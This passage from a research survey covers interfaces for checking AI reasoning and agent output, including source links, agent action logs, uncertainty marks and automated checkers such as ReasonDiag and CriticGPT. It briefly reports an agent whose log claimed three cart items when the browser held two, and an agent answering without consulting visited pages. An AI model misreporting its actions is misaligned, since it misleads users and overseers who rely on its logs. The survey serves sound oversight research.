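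Making sources more visible doesn't necessarily lead people to open them. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) asked 394 people to write short essays on controversial topics with help from an AI. One group saw no sources. The others saw them in a collapsed list, on cards that popped up over each citation, in a list below the answer, or in a sidebar that placed each source level with its citation.

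People moved the pointer over sources about 25 times on average when the details were always visible, and about four or five times when the details were hidden. These counts overstate the difference in attention, since a pointer can cross a visible card by accident. People clicked less than once on average in every format. They clicked least with the pop-up cards, possibly because the preview seemed sufficient.

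The sidebar was also the only format that significantly increased people's agreement with the claims about their topic, compared with showing no sources. This was one of many comparisons, so the result may be due to chance. If it is real, putting evidence next to a claim can make the claim more persuasive even when few people open the evidence.

### Criticality

A link can also show whether a passage supports or contradicts the claim. In *Criticality*, Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026) describe a system that does this for decisions that rely on long reports. Before building it, they interviewed five professionals, one of whom wanted an AI to show "exactly where, which table and which data point" a claim came from.

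Criticality does not display a model's existing trace. It writes the reasoning as a series of editable elements, including the goal, assumptions, points of view, a comparison of options, and implications. Users can correct each element before the system generates the next. The links work as follows:

1. The system searches the report for passages related to each claim.
2. A model rates each passage on a five-level scale: strong support, weak support, neutral, weak contradiction or strong contradiction.
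3. A small bar chart beside the claim shows how many passages fall into each category, and clicking on a passage opens it in the report.
4. The system switches off claims that have too little support or that the report contradicts. Later elements use only the claims that are switched on, but users can switch any claim back on.

Chang and colleagues give the example of a student using a 290-page report on jobs to choose a career. The system switches off an assumption about how quickly people can learn technical skills because one chart weakly contradicts it. The student opens the chart, decides that his own situation matters more than the general trend, and switches the assumption back on.

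That student looked at the evidence, but someone in a hurry might leave the settings as they are. A sound assumption would then drop out of the reasoning just because the report doesn't cover it. The ratings can also be wrong, and a false claim stays switched on if the model misreads a passage as support.

In a comparison of Criticality with ChatGPT 5 Pro, 13 people each made two decisions from documents, one with each tool, and wrote a rationale for each decision. Raters who did not know which tool had been used judged the rationales written with Criticality better. Participants often preferred Criticality and used it to correct the reasoning as they worked. But the study can't show how much the links helped, because Criticality also had editable elements, advice on weak reasoning and a table for comparing options. Better rationales also don't show that people caught more false claims.

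### Action logs of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools such as a web browser. Its log mixes reasoning with a record of its actions, and users can check that record against screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who asked an agent to order a pizza. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

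In a later study by the same team, 12 people used three displays to judge an agent's finished answers. All three linked to annotated screenshots. People recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a cited summary, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was used for different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Links should make it unnecessary to rely on plausibility in this way.

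The team then added such a list to the ordinary log. Clicking a requirement highlighted the relevant text and screenshot. Another 12 people each checked four answers with this version and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers were wrong.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) links answers to live web pages instead of screenshots. The researchers examined 96 logs by hand and found that only about a quarter of the steps were needed to check the answer. In HANSEL, a model picks out the relevant pages, and the system reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place and highlights the evidence in red. For example, if the agent looked for the cheapest student apartment in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can see the wrong location and correct it on the page. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four with HANSEL and four with ordinary source links, and could see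 the full log in both cases.

| Display | Correct responses when the agent was wrong | Correct responses when the agent was right | Average time | Confidence, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 233 s | 4.17 |
| Log with linked requirements (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 13 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 221 s | 4.60 |
| Source links and log (Zhang and colleagues) | 17 of 28 | 25 of 28 | 168 s | 4.82 |
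| HANSEL and log (Zhang and colleagues) | 19 of 28 | 27 of 28 | 130 s | 6.05 |

(The counts follow from the papers' averages and percentages. The times for the last two rows cover only correct responses. In that study, people had to supply the right answer, not just reject the wrong one.)

Neither design clearly helped people deal with wrong answers. With linked requirements, people found errors faster (230 seconds versus 271) but did not find more of them. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.82, compared with 3.64 with the ordinary log. The design may have contributed to this, because the researchers wrote the list by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete got a green tick.

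HANSEL saved more time, and participants were slightly more accurate on both right and wrong answers, though these differences were not statistically significant. Their confidence rose much more than their accuracy. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct.

People can also understand a log better without getting better at finding errors. In a test of *AgentGUI*, a 2026 interface for following long-running agents, eight people answered questions about what agents had done. They answered faster with AgentGUI and got 93% right, compared with 80% with the other interface. Most of the questions were about things like how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced.

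HANSEL's links had errors. The model found 86% of the pages that the researchers had marked by hand as evidence, and about 20% of the pages it chose were not evidence. It also sometimes produced evidence snippets that did not appear on the page. Users can spot an invented snippet when the software finds nothing to highlight, but the display doesn't show that a page is missing, so they would have to go back to the full log to find it.

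Users can more easily notice when an answer has no evidence at all. When asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia, one agent answered from "domain knowledge" without relying on any page it had visited. Zhang and colleagues point out that HANSEL would show no evidence pages for such an answer, so the user would know that it still needed checking.

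## Marking uncertain steps

A link lets a reader check a step against its source, but it doesn't show which of several hundred steps most need checking. An interface can shade the doubtful steps or add a sentence such as "I'm not sure about this". It can choose which steps to mark using signals such as the model's own probabilities, agreement among several attempts at the problem, or the model's stated confidence. User studies have had mixed results. In one, phrases expressing doubt helped people reject wrong medical answers. In another, marks on individual steps led people to open fewer sources and did not make them more accurate.

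### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Software can combine the probabilities of the n tokens in a step into one score:

step uncertainty = 1 − exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n]

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used this formula for single words, which may consist of several tokens. Applied to two steps of the library trace, with invented probabilities, it gives:

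| Text | Probability of each token | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3: "So 90 books remain." | 0.30, 0.90, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 24% |
| Step 4: "120 ÷ 3 = 40" | 0.60, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 11% |

Step 3 gets the lower score, although step 4 is the more uncertain one. In step 4, the model might have written 90 instead of 120, but four nearly certain tokens raise the average. In step 3, the low probability of "So" means only that the sentence could have started with another word. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) describes the same problem with commas, which often have low probabilities although they don't matter. It first replaces plain probability with a measure that does not penalize harmless choices. It then scores a text by its least reliable tokens, which avoids the dilution caused by averaging.

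*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) uses token probabilities without showing them to users. It stops a trace early if the model's confidence over a group of tokens falls too low, and gives confident traces more weight in a vote on the answer. The original groups were 2,048 tokens long, according to *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026). Groups of that size may be enough for discarding bad traces, but each can contain dozens of steps, so a low confidence score would not show a reader which step to check.

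### Agreement among repeated samples

If a model solves the same problem several times, a step that appears in most of the solutions is more likely to be right. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, turn this into a score:

step confidence = average, over the other solutions, of the highest similarity between this step and any step in that solution

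Suppose the model solves the library problem ten more times, and two steps have a similarity of 1 if they contain the same calculation and 0 otherwise. If the library lends the school 30 books in eight solutions and 40 in the other two, step 4 scores 0.2. Step 2, which all ten solutions share, scores 1.

Liu and colleagues tested several signals on 20 solutions per problem. The table shows results for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each figure is the chance that a correct step gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

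| Signal | School arithmetic | Questions that need several facts | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Model's judgement of whether the step is true | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Agreement with other solutions | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Agreement, using a trained model of how steps connect | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Average token probability scored below 0.5 in eight of the nine combinations of model and problem set, so the models tended to give wrong steps higher probabilities than right ones. Agreement did much better on the two easier sets but only slightly better than guessing on competition mathematics, where readers would most need help.

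These figures also overstate how well agreement would work in a product, because Liu and colleagues compared each step only with solutions known to have the right answer, and a product would not have that answer. When they used the most common answer instead, the trained version's score on the questions that need several facts fell only from 0.81 to 0.78 for the DeepSeek model, but from 0.65 to 0.57 for a small Llama model whose most common answer was often wrong. A correct but unusual method also scores low because few other solutions use it. Generating 20 long traces to mark one takes a lot of computation.

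### Confidence in words

The easiest way to gauge uncertainty is to ask the model how confident it is. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) prompts the model for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, tells it that users will rely on the figure, and asks it to try not to overestimate. The figure may still not be useful. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, models rated their wrong traces almost as highly as their correct ones.

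A model may also express doubt in a trace without being asked to. In one 97-step trace that Chen and colleagues used to test their error-finding tool, the model made errors and expressed uncertainty about them in later steps. Software that marks the sentence containing the doubt would mark the wrong step in such a trace, so it has to identify the earlier step that the doubt is about.

People also interpret verbal confidence in ways that are hard to predict. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% with "I'm quite sure it's". A model that chooses among the last three phrases more or less at random could change users' decisions even though the wording reflects no difference in confidence.

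### Errors that the model repeats with confidence

All three signals can miss a false premise. If the model misreads "the remaining books" as all the books, it may assign 120 a high probability, write it in every sample, and report full confidence. The later steps will look reliable too, because the arithmetic, 120 − 30 − 40 = 50, is correct.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with short factual questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 extra samples. A method based on agreement among samples scored 0.82 to 0.92, on the same scale as above, at separating right answers from other errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. Token probability also did worse on them. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly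 more. As models improve, a higher proportion of their errors may therefore be ones that these signals can't find.

Different models rarely share these errors. When one Qwen model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a question, a larger Llama model consistently gave that answer too in only 9.6% of cases. This supports having a separate model check the trace.

Error detectors can also miss mistakes in mathematics traces. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), 67.1% of failed traces contained no false equation. A detector that looked for signs of error within the trace flagged 12% of the traces in which the model correctly carried out a wrong plan, and 18.3% of the correct traces. For that kind of error, a flag was therefore weak evidence that the trace was correct. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) likewise found that token-level uncertainty did not always match correctness,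 particularly when models learned from material in the prompt.

### What closed models make available

A developer who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every token, but closed reasoning models provide much less. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message stating that token log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reported getting probabilities for the words of the answer, but only with reasoning switched off.

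Google's newer models give users less access to token probabilities. The developer J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities, although 2.5 Flash had. A user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* said the feature worked one day and returned an error the next.

Agreement and stated confidence need only text, so developers can use them with any model. But when a company returns a summary instead of the trace, developers can compare only the summaries or the solutions that the model writes out in its answers, and neither comparison shows whether the hidden steps agree.

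### Calibration and thresholds

Marks that show how likely each step is to be correct are calibrated if they match how often the steps are correct. For example, about 80% of the steps marked as 80% likely to be correct should be correct. To measure calibration, researchers group steps with similar scores and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. If the steps in a group are marked as 90% likely to be correct and 70% of them are correct, the calibration error for that group is 0.20.

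*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that the calibration error of token probabilities rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. It had no labels for individual steps, so it compared confidence with whether the final answer was right. The result shows that probabilities at later steps were a poorer guide to the final answer, but not that uncertainty marks on those steps were less accurate.

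A well-calibrated mark can still be useless. If 97% of steps are correct, a display that marks every step as 97% certain is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the reader decide where to look. A signal can also rank steps well but be badly calibrated. For the model Phi-4-reasoning on school arithmetic, the trained version of agreement in Liu and colleagues' study was the best at telling right steps from wrong ones (0.79), but its calibration error was 0.34. An interface could use those scores to choose which steps to mark, but should not show them as percentages.

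Choosing which steps to mark requires a threshold. Suppose a trace has 200 steps and five of them are wrong:

| Threshold | Steps marked | Errors marked | Errors missed | Correct steps marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark only very doubtful steps | 12 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Mark slightly doubtful steps too | 50 | 4 | 1 | 46 |

The lower threshold catches two more errors but adds 36 needless checks, which take nine minutes at 15 seconds each. With the higher threshold, a reader who assumes unmarked steps are safe will miss three errors, some of which they might have found by reading the whole trace without marks.

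Villavicencio and colleagues let users of their word-level display adjust the threshold. This makes sense because users know how serious a mistake would be for them. However, they don't know how many errors each setting would miss.

### Highlighting uncertain code

An early test of whether marks based on probability help people involved programming tools. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers to correct code written by OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer did three tasks of up to ten minutes: one without highlights, one with highlights on tokens with a probability below about 0.69, and one with highlights on tokens people were likely to edit.

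To predict the edits, the researchers had earlier asked other programmers to fix the same code. They highlighted a token if at least four of the six programmers who worked on that task had changed it. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of code in total.

| Average result | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Tests that the finished code passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
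| Highlighted tokens that people edited | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

People worked significantly faster when likely edits were highlighted than when low-probability tokens were. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. Highlighting low-probability tokens gave no measurable benefit over plain code.

One possible reason is that a model has many reasonable choices when it names a variable or starts a new block, so each choice has a low probability even if nothing is wrong. In one task, the low-probability highlights fell on correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", while the likely-edit highlight covered only the stray "0" that made the code fail. In another task, the low-probability highlights missed a wrong function name because the model had given it a high probability.

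The likely-edit highlights were close to an answer key, since they came from people who had already corrected the same code. They show that accurate marks can save time, but a product would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest learning to do this from records of how programmers edit code. Even the accurate marks were incomplete. Deleting the stray "0" made the code pass all the tests, but it would still have failed in one case the tests did not cover.

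All three pieces of code contained errors, so the experiment also couldn't measure whether highlights lead programmers to change correct code.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Expressing doubt in words can reduce over-reliance. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from an AI that was right on four of the questions. In one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

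People who sometimes saw the first-person phrase answered 72.8% of questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for those who saw the AI's answers without any such phrase. Those who sometimes saw the impersonal phrase answered 67.9% correctly, a smaller improvement that was not statistically significant. People without AI did best, at 74.2%, mainly because the AI was wrong so often.

The researchers placed the phrases at random, so a phrase gave no information about whether an answer was right. The table shows how the phrases affected people's decisions. The d′ values, which measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones, are approximations calculated from the paper's estimates.

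| Answers | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no phrases | 33.0% | 11.5% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, answers without the phrase | 43.6% | 7.8% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, answers with the phrase | 52.0% | 10.8% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, answers without the phrase | 32.8% | 5.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, answers with the phrase | 48.0% | 16.9% | 0.91 |

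Within the first-person group, the phrase made people reject more of both the correct and incorrect answers, and their ability to tell the two apart (d′) barely changed. But even on answers without the phrase, this group did better than the group that never saw one. Seeing occasional expressions of doubt may have made people more careful throughout. If so, the phrase worked as a general reminder, and a permanent notice might lose that effect as people get used to it. A calibrated phrase could help more because it would appear mostly on wrong answers.

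People still accepted 48% of the wrong answers that the AI had introduced with "I'm not sure" or a similar phrase.

### A sentence of confidence after the reasoning

*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested statements of confidence or uncertainty added to an AI's reasoning. Each of the 68 participants saw six factual questions, each with an AI's answer and a short written rationale. Three rationales were sound and three contained a deliberate flaw. Rationales ended with a statement that the AI was confident in its reasoning, a statement that it was unsure, or no such statement.

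People accepted 96% of answers with an added sentence expressing confidence, 91% with no added sentence and 84% with one expressing doubt. They accepted 94% of answers with a sound rationale and 86% with a flawed one. The added sentence therefore affected acceptance about as much as the soundness of the reasoning did, although it gave no information about the reasoning or the answer.

These results don't show that the confident sentence increased over-reliance, because the AI's answers all seem to have been correct. In the paper's example, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast. The flawed rationale places Miami in California and then on the Atlantic, but the answer stays the same. This seems to have held for every question, because the researchers took the answers from a fact-checking dataset and changed only the rationales. If so, every rejection was a case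 of under-reliance, and the doubtful sentence caused more of it.

Sun and colleagues also state that flawed rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale, but no group in their experiment saw answers alone.

The experiment also varied when the rationale appeared. People accepted 89% of answers when it appeared immediately, 95% when it appeared after a short delay, and 88% when they had to press a button to see it. These differences were not significant, but each group had only 22 or 23 people, so the data don't rule out a real difference of about ten percentage points between immediate display and the button. Because the experiment included no wrong answers, it can't show whether hiding the rationale behind a button helps people catch them.

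### Marks on words, steps and whole answers

Villavicencio and colleagues compared uncertainty marks at three levels of detail in an experiment with 192 people and eight medical questions, four of which the AI, GPT-4o-mini, answered correctly. One group saw no marks, another saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer, and a third saw words shaded by their token probability. The fourth saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and arguments for and against it, each with a percentage that the model had stated.

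| Marks on | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.7% | 17.3% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 55.1% | 23.4% | 61.7% |
| Steps | 51.9% | 18.0% | 64.6% |
| Words | 57.3% | 11.4% | 64.8% |

(The paper's own table gives slightly different figures for wrong and right answers from its text, which is the source here.)

No kind of mark significantly changed accuracy. People with word marks agreed with the AI more often overall (73.0% versus 67.4% without marks), possibly because most words in a fluent answer have high probabilities, so a lightly shaded page looks reassuring.

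People who saw step marks opened the AI's links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those without marks, and searched the web less often. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge reliability without outside sources. But people with marks accepted as many wrong answers as those without, so the diagram did not improve their judgment.

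The comparison has two weaknesses. The diagram differed from the other displays in both layout and signal, so the marks may not be what stopped people from opening links. The researchers also deliberately left the signals uncorrected, including the overconfidence that language models often show when they are wrong, and better signals might have led to better decisions.

A mark on a single step also can't show every kind of doubt. When *U-Lens* (2026) asked people where they felt unsure in long AI answers, they pointed to words, sentences and passages, but also to conflicts between sentences. The library error is such a conflict, so a useful mark would highlight both the 120 in step 4 and the 90 in step 3.

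None of these user studies marked steps in a reasoning model's own trace. Liu and colleagues showed marked steps to models that had answered wrongly, and the models corrected up to 13.5% more of their mistakes than when told only that the answer was wrong. Users would have a harder task, because the models had been told their answers were wrong, while a user doesn't know whether there is a mistake. A test with people should include a group that sees the same number of marks on randomly chosen steps. If that group caught as many errors as people with the real marks, the benefit would come from a general warning to be careful, which an interface could give without identifying uncertain steps.

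## Showing an automated checker's verdict

Some interfaces show the verdict of separate software that checks a model's steps, because the model's own uncertainty cannot reveal an error that the model makes confidently every time. In several experiments, people were better at judging AI output with a checker's help than alone, but they were seldom better than the checker by itself. In the most detailed comparison, the evidence a checker had found helped people more than its verdict did.

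### What the checkers take in and return

| Checker | Takes in | Returns | Cannot judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained step verifier | The question, the earlier steps and the current step | A score for the current step | Why a step is wrong, if it returns only a score |
| Critic model | The question and the whole answer | Comments on quoted parts of the answer | Reliably, whether its own objections are real |
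| Fact-checker with web search | A factual claim | Passages for and against the claim, often with a verdict | Claims that no source covers, or whether a true claim is relevant |
| Formal solver or proof checker | Formulas or code | Whether the conclusion follows | Whether the formulas match the original wording |

A trained step verifier, also called a process reward model, learns from steps labeled correct or incorrect. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to turn its step scores into one score for the whole trace, which are to take the lowest or the average. Suppose a verifier gives step 4 of the library trace 0.2 and each of the other five steps 0.95. The lowest score is 0.2, but the average is 0.83, which makes the trace look sound.

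Some verifiers also write feedback, as *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains. A general-purpose model can do this with instructions alone. *PRISM* (2026) prompts a model to give each step a score of +1, 0 or −1 and a note of up to 12 words. Any later step that depends on a wrong one also gets −1. In the library trace, steps 4, 5 and 6 would all get −1, so the reader would have to look for the first −1 to locate the error.

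Models without special training can be poor judges of steps. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that some of these models tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution, while others tried one method after another until they reached their length limit. A verifier can also reject a wrong solution for the wrong reason. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test for verifiers, therefore scores them separately on judging each step, judging the whole response and finding the first error. A product that shows verdicts beside individual steps needs a verifier that judges each step well.

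### How ReasonDiag finds errors

Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag, a system that combines web search with a logic solver. One of their examples is a trace about how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The trace gives the launch year as 1992, but it was 1990. ReasonDiag checks a trace in five stages:

1. **Segmentation.** The software cuts the trace into sentences and treats each one as a step.
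2. **Sorting.** GPT-5 labels each step by function, using the eight labels of Bogdan and colleagues. It also sets aside steps that make no checkable claim, such as "Let us consider this approach".
3. **Premise tree.** For each remaining step, GPT-5 lists the earlier steps it directly relies on. "So we compute 2025 − 1992" relies on the claim about the launch.
4. **Fact search.** A tool called Loki turns the step into small queries, searches the web and sorts the results into supporting, refuting and irrelevant evidence. If the sources conflict or the search finds none, ReasonDiag flags the step as a factual error.
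5. **Logic check.** GPT-5 translates the step and its premises into formulas, and then into code for Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together.

For step 4 of the library trace, the formulas might be:

```
total = 120
remaining = total - total / 4
school = remaining / 3
school = 40
```

The first three lines imply that `school` is 30, so Z3 would find a contradiction with the fourth. But if GPT-5 wrote the third line as `school = total / 3`, Z3 would find no contradiction. GPT-5 receives the earlier reasoning when it translates a step, so it could copy a misreading from the trace into the formulas.

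It is also unclear how the logic check treats a step that goes beyond its premises without contradicting them. The usual test is whether the premises can all be true while the conclusion is false. If they can't, the conclusion follows. Chen and colleagues instead describe checking the conclusion together with its premises, and they say that any unstated assumption makes this check fail. But an unsupported conclusion can still be compatible with its premises, so it should pass such a check.

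The display has three linked panels. The first, an overview, shows the steps as circles along a line, with errors in red. Red arcs run forward from each error to the later steps that depend on it, and grey arcs run back from expressions of doubt to the steps they concern. The second panel groups the steps into sections with short summaries and draws lines from premises to conclusions. A step that is valid in itself but relies on an error, such as the subtraction in the Hubble trace, appears as a green circle with a red outline. The third panel contains the full text.

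When the user clicks a step that ReasonDiag has flagged, a window shows why. For a factual error, the window contains the evidence for and against the claim. For a logical error, it lists the premises, but the user has to work out what is wrong.

### How many of its flags are right

Chen and colleagues tested ReasonDiag on 13 traces with 2,030 sentences, of which 1,171 made a checkable claim. Ten people marked the errors by hand, including those that the model later corrected. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-5 two existing prompts for finding errors. GPT-5 found only about 4% of the errors with one prompt. The table shows the results for the other prompt and what they would mean for traces containing 100 real errors.

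| | ReasonDiag | GPT-5 with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (wrong steps flagged ÷ all steps flagged) | 0.306 | 0.432 |
| Recall (wrong steps flagged ÷ all wrong steps) | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Errors flagged, out of 100 | 80 | 66 |
| Errors missed, out of 100 | 20 | 34 |
| Correct steps also flagged | about 180 | about 87 |

ReasonDiag would find 14 more errors than the prompt but add more than 90 false flags, about seven for each extra error. Dismissing 180 false flags at 20 seconds each would take an hour. Chen and colleagues accept the extra false flags because a missed error either misleads users or forces them to search the whole trace, whereas a false flag only gives them one more step to check.

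These counts are approximate because the researchers calculated precision, recall and F1 for each trace and then averaged them. The average F1 scores are 0.386 for ReasonDiag and 0.470 for the prompt, whereas F1 computed from the average precision and recall would be 0.44 and 0.52.

The averages also hide large differences between traces. ReasonDiag's precision ranged from 0.05 to 0.79, and in four of the 13 traces fewer than one flag in ten was correct. One mistaken flag can lead to many others. In one trace, ReasonDiag flagged 18 steps in a row because its fact-checker rejected a true statement about sums of consecutive integers. The fact-checker had mistaken a related but different claim from a web search for a refutation.

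These inherited flags made up 44% of all false flags. A reader who traces them to their source can dismiss a whole run of them at once. But even without them, ReasonDiag would flag about one correct step for every real error.

Sixteen people then used ReasonDiag to find the errors in two traces. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 6.25 on average for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that it works better than reading plain text, but nobody in this study used plain text, and the paper does not report how many errors people found. One participant said that when many lines crossed, it became "impossible to tell which node connects to which". Another said that finding the root cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

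### Whether people do better with a checker

In an early experiment with a critic model, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to point out mistakes in ChatGPT's code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described them, and then ranked critiques of the code. CriticGPT learned to write critiques that ranked highly.

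Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed code with or without CriticGPT. Those who used it started from its critique and could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own. Their reviews covered the serious problems more completely than those of people working alone, but not more completely than CriticGPT's own. They contributed mainly by deleting bad comments. The joint reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than reviews by people alone. CriticGPT could also be set to write shorter critiques, which made fewer false claims but missed more bugs. The joint reviews balanced these two kinds of error better than CriticGPT did at any setting.

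*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports a study of people who checked facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The researchers' AI fact-checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that gave the most common verdict as its confidence. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, versus 80.6% for a majority vote of people working alone.

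However, people did better than the AI fact-checker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. The researchers therefore had people judge these sentences and used the AI's verdict for the rest. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people could see the evidence the AI had found. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they measured accuracy on. When people judged every sentence with the AI's help, they did better than people without it but did not outperform the AI.

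Judgements of quality show a similar pattern. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experienced teachers scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own.

| Task | People alone | Checker alone | People with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 least certain sentences (accuracy) | 69.3% | 60.5% | 73.3%, with evidence |
| All 1,918 sentences (accuracy) | 80.6% | 87.7% | 91.3%, with the AI judging the sentences it was sure of |
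| Teaching videos (average error in points, lower is better) | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The teachers' scores improved, but the AI's were even better. The comparison is biased towards the AI, because the researcher who set the reference scores had read its comments. The teachers might also have improved on a second look without any help, and the experiment had no control group to test this.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 with similar results. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding people usually lowered accuracy when the AI was better than they were, but the combination usually did better than either alone when people were better. This is a good reason to send people the cases on which the checker is weakest, as Jain and colleagues did.

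### Accepting a wrong flag

If a checker flags a correct step, the reader may reject a right answer. In the library problem, a checker might flag step 2 on the grounds that the boxes could hold different numbers of books, although the problem states that each holds 15. A reader who can see the problem can dismiss this flag, but flags on more technical steps are harder to assess.

False alarms can be common even when a critic is useful. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT's reports therefore led people to bad answers more often than random rechecking would have, but about three quarters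 of them did not reveal a serious problem. Some second contractors may also have agreed only because the critique persuaded them.

Dong and colleagues directly tested whether people recognize bad verdicts. Without telling the teachers, they changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, then asked the teachers how much they agreed with each score. For a randomly chosen pair of one sound and one altered score, the teachers would agree more with the sound one about 77% of the time. This is clearly better than chance, but the researchers used only errors that people could verify from the video, and they had told the teachers that the AI could be wrong.

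Showing several people the same critique can also make their judgements less independent. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The AI rated its own critique 8 and found no faults in it. This is only an illustration, since it involved four people and one paper, but it suggests that a second reader adds less protection against mistakes if both readers rely on the same checker.

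A system can reduce false flags by checking each flag before showing it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye et al., 2026) describes OSVerify, in which a model first looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in smaller and smaller parts of it. The model then examines each suspected error separately and labels it unreal, minor or substantial. OSVerify rejects the solution only if the model labels at least one error substantial.

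Judging a specific objection is easier than judging a whole solution. On research-level mathematics, one model scored 0.68 at telling valid solutions from invalid ones and 0.90 at telling substantial errors from other objections. Guessing would score 0.5. People may also benefit from flags that identify a specific fault. For example, "Step 4 divides 120, but 90 books remain" is easier to confirm or dismiss than a red mark on step 4.

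Stricter checking does not always make verdicts more accurate. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports an evaluation of AI judges on proofs submitted to a mathematics contest. For proofs in ordinary language, giving the judges summaries of each submission and lists of possible issues reduced overly generous "correct" verdicts from 7.1% to 4.9% of all verdicts, but increased verdicts harsher than the human graders' from 13.9% to 18.0%. Agreement with the human graders fell slightly, from 66.2% to 63.3%. For program code, agreement rose from 54.2% to 63.3%. The human graders also used AI summaries and paid special attention to the issues listed there, so their verdicts were not fully independent of AI.

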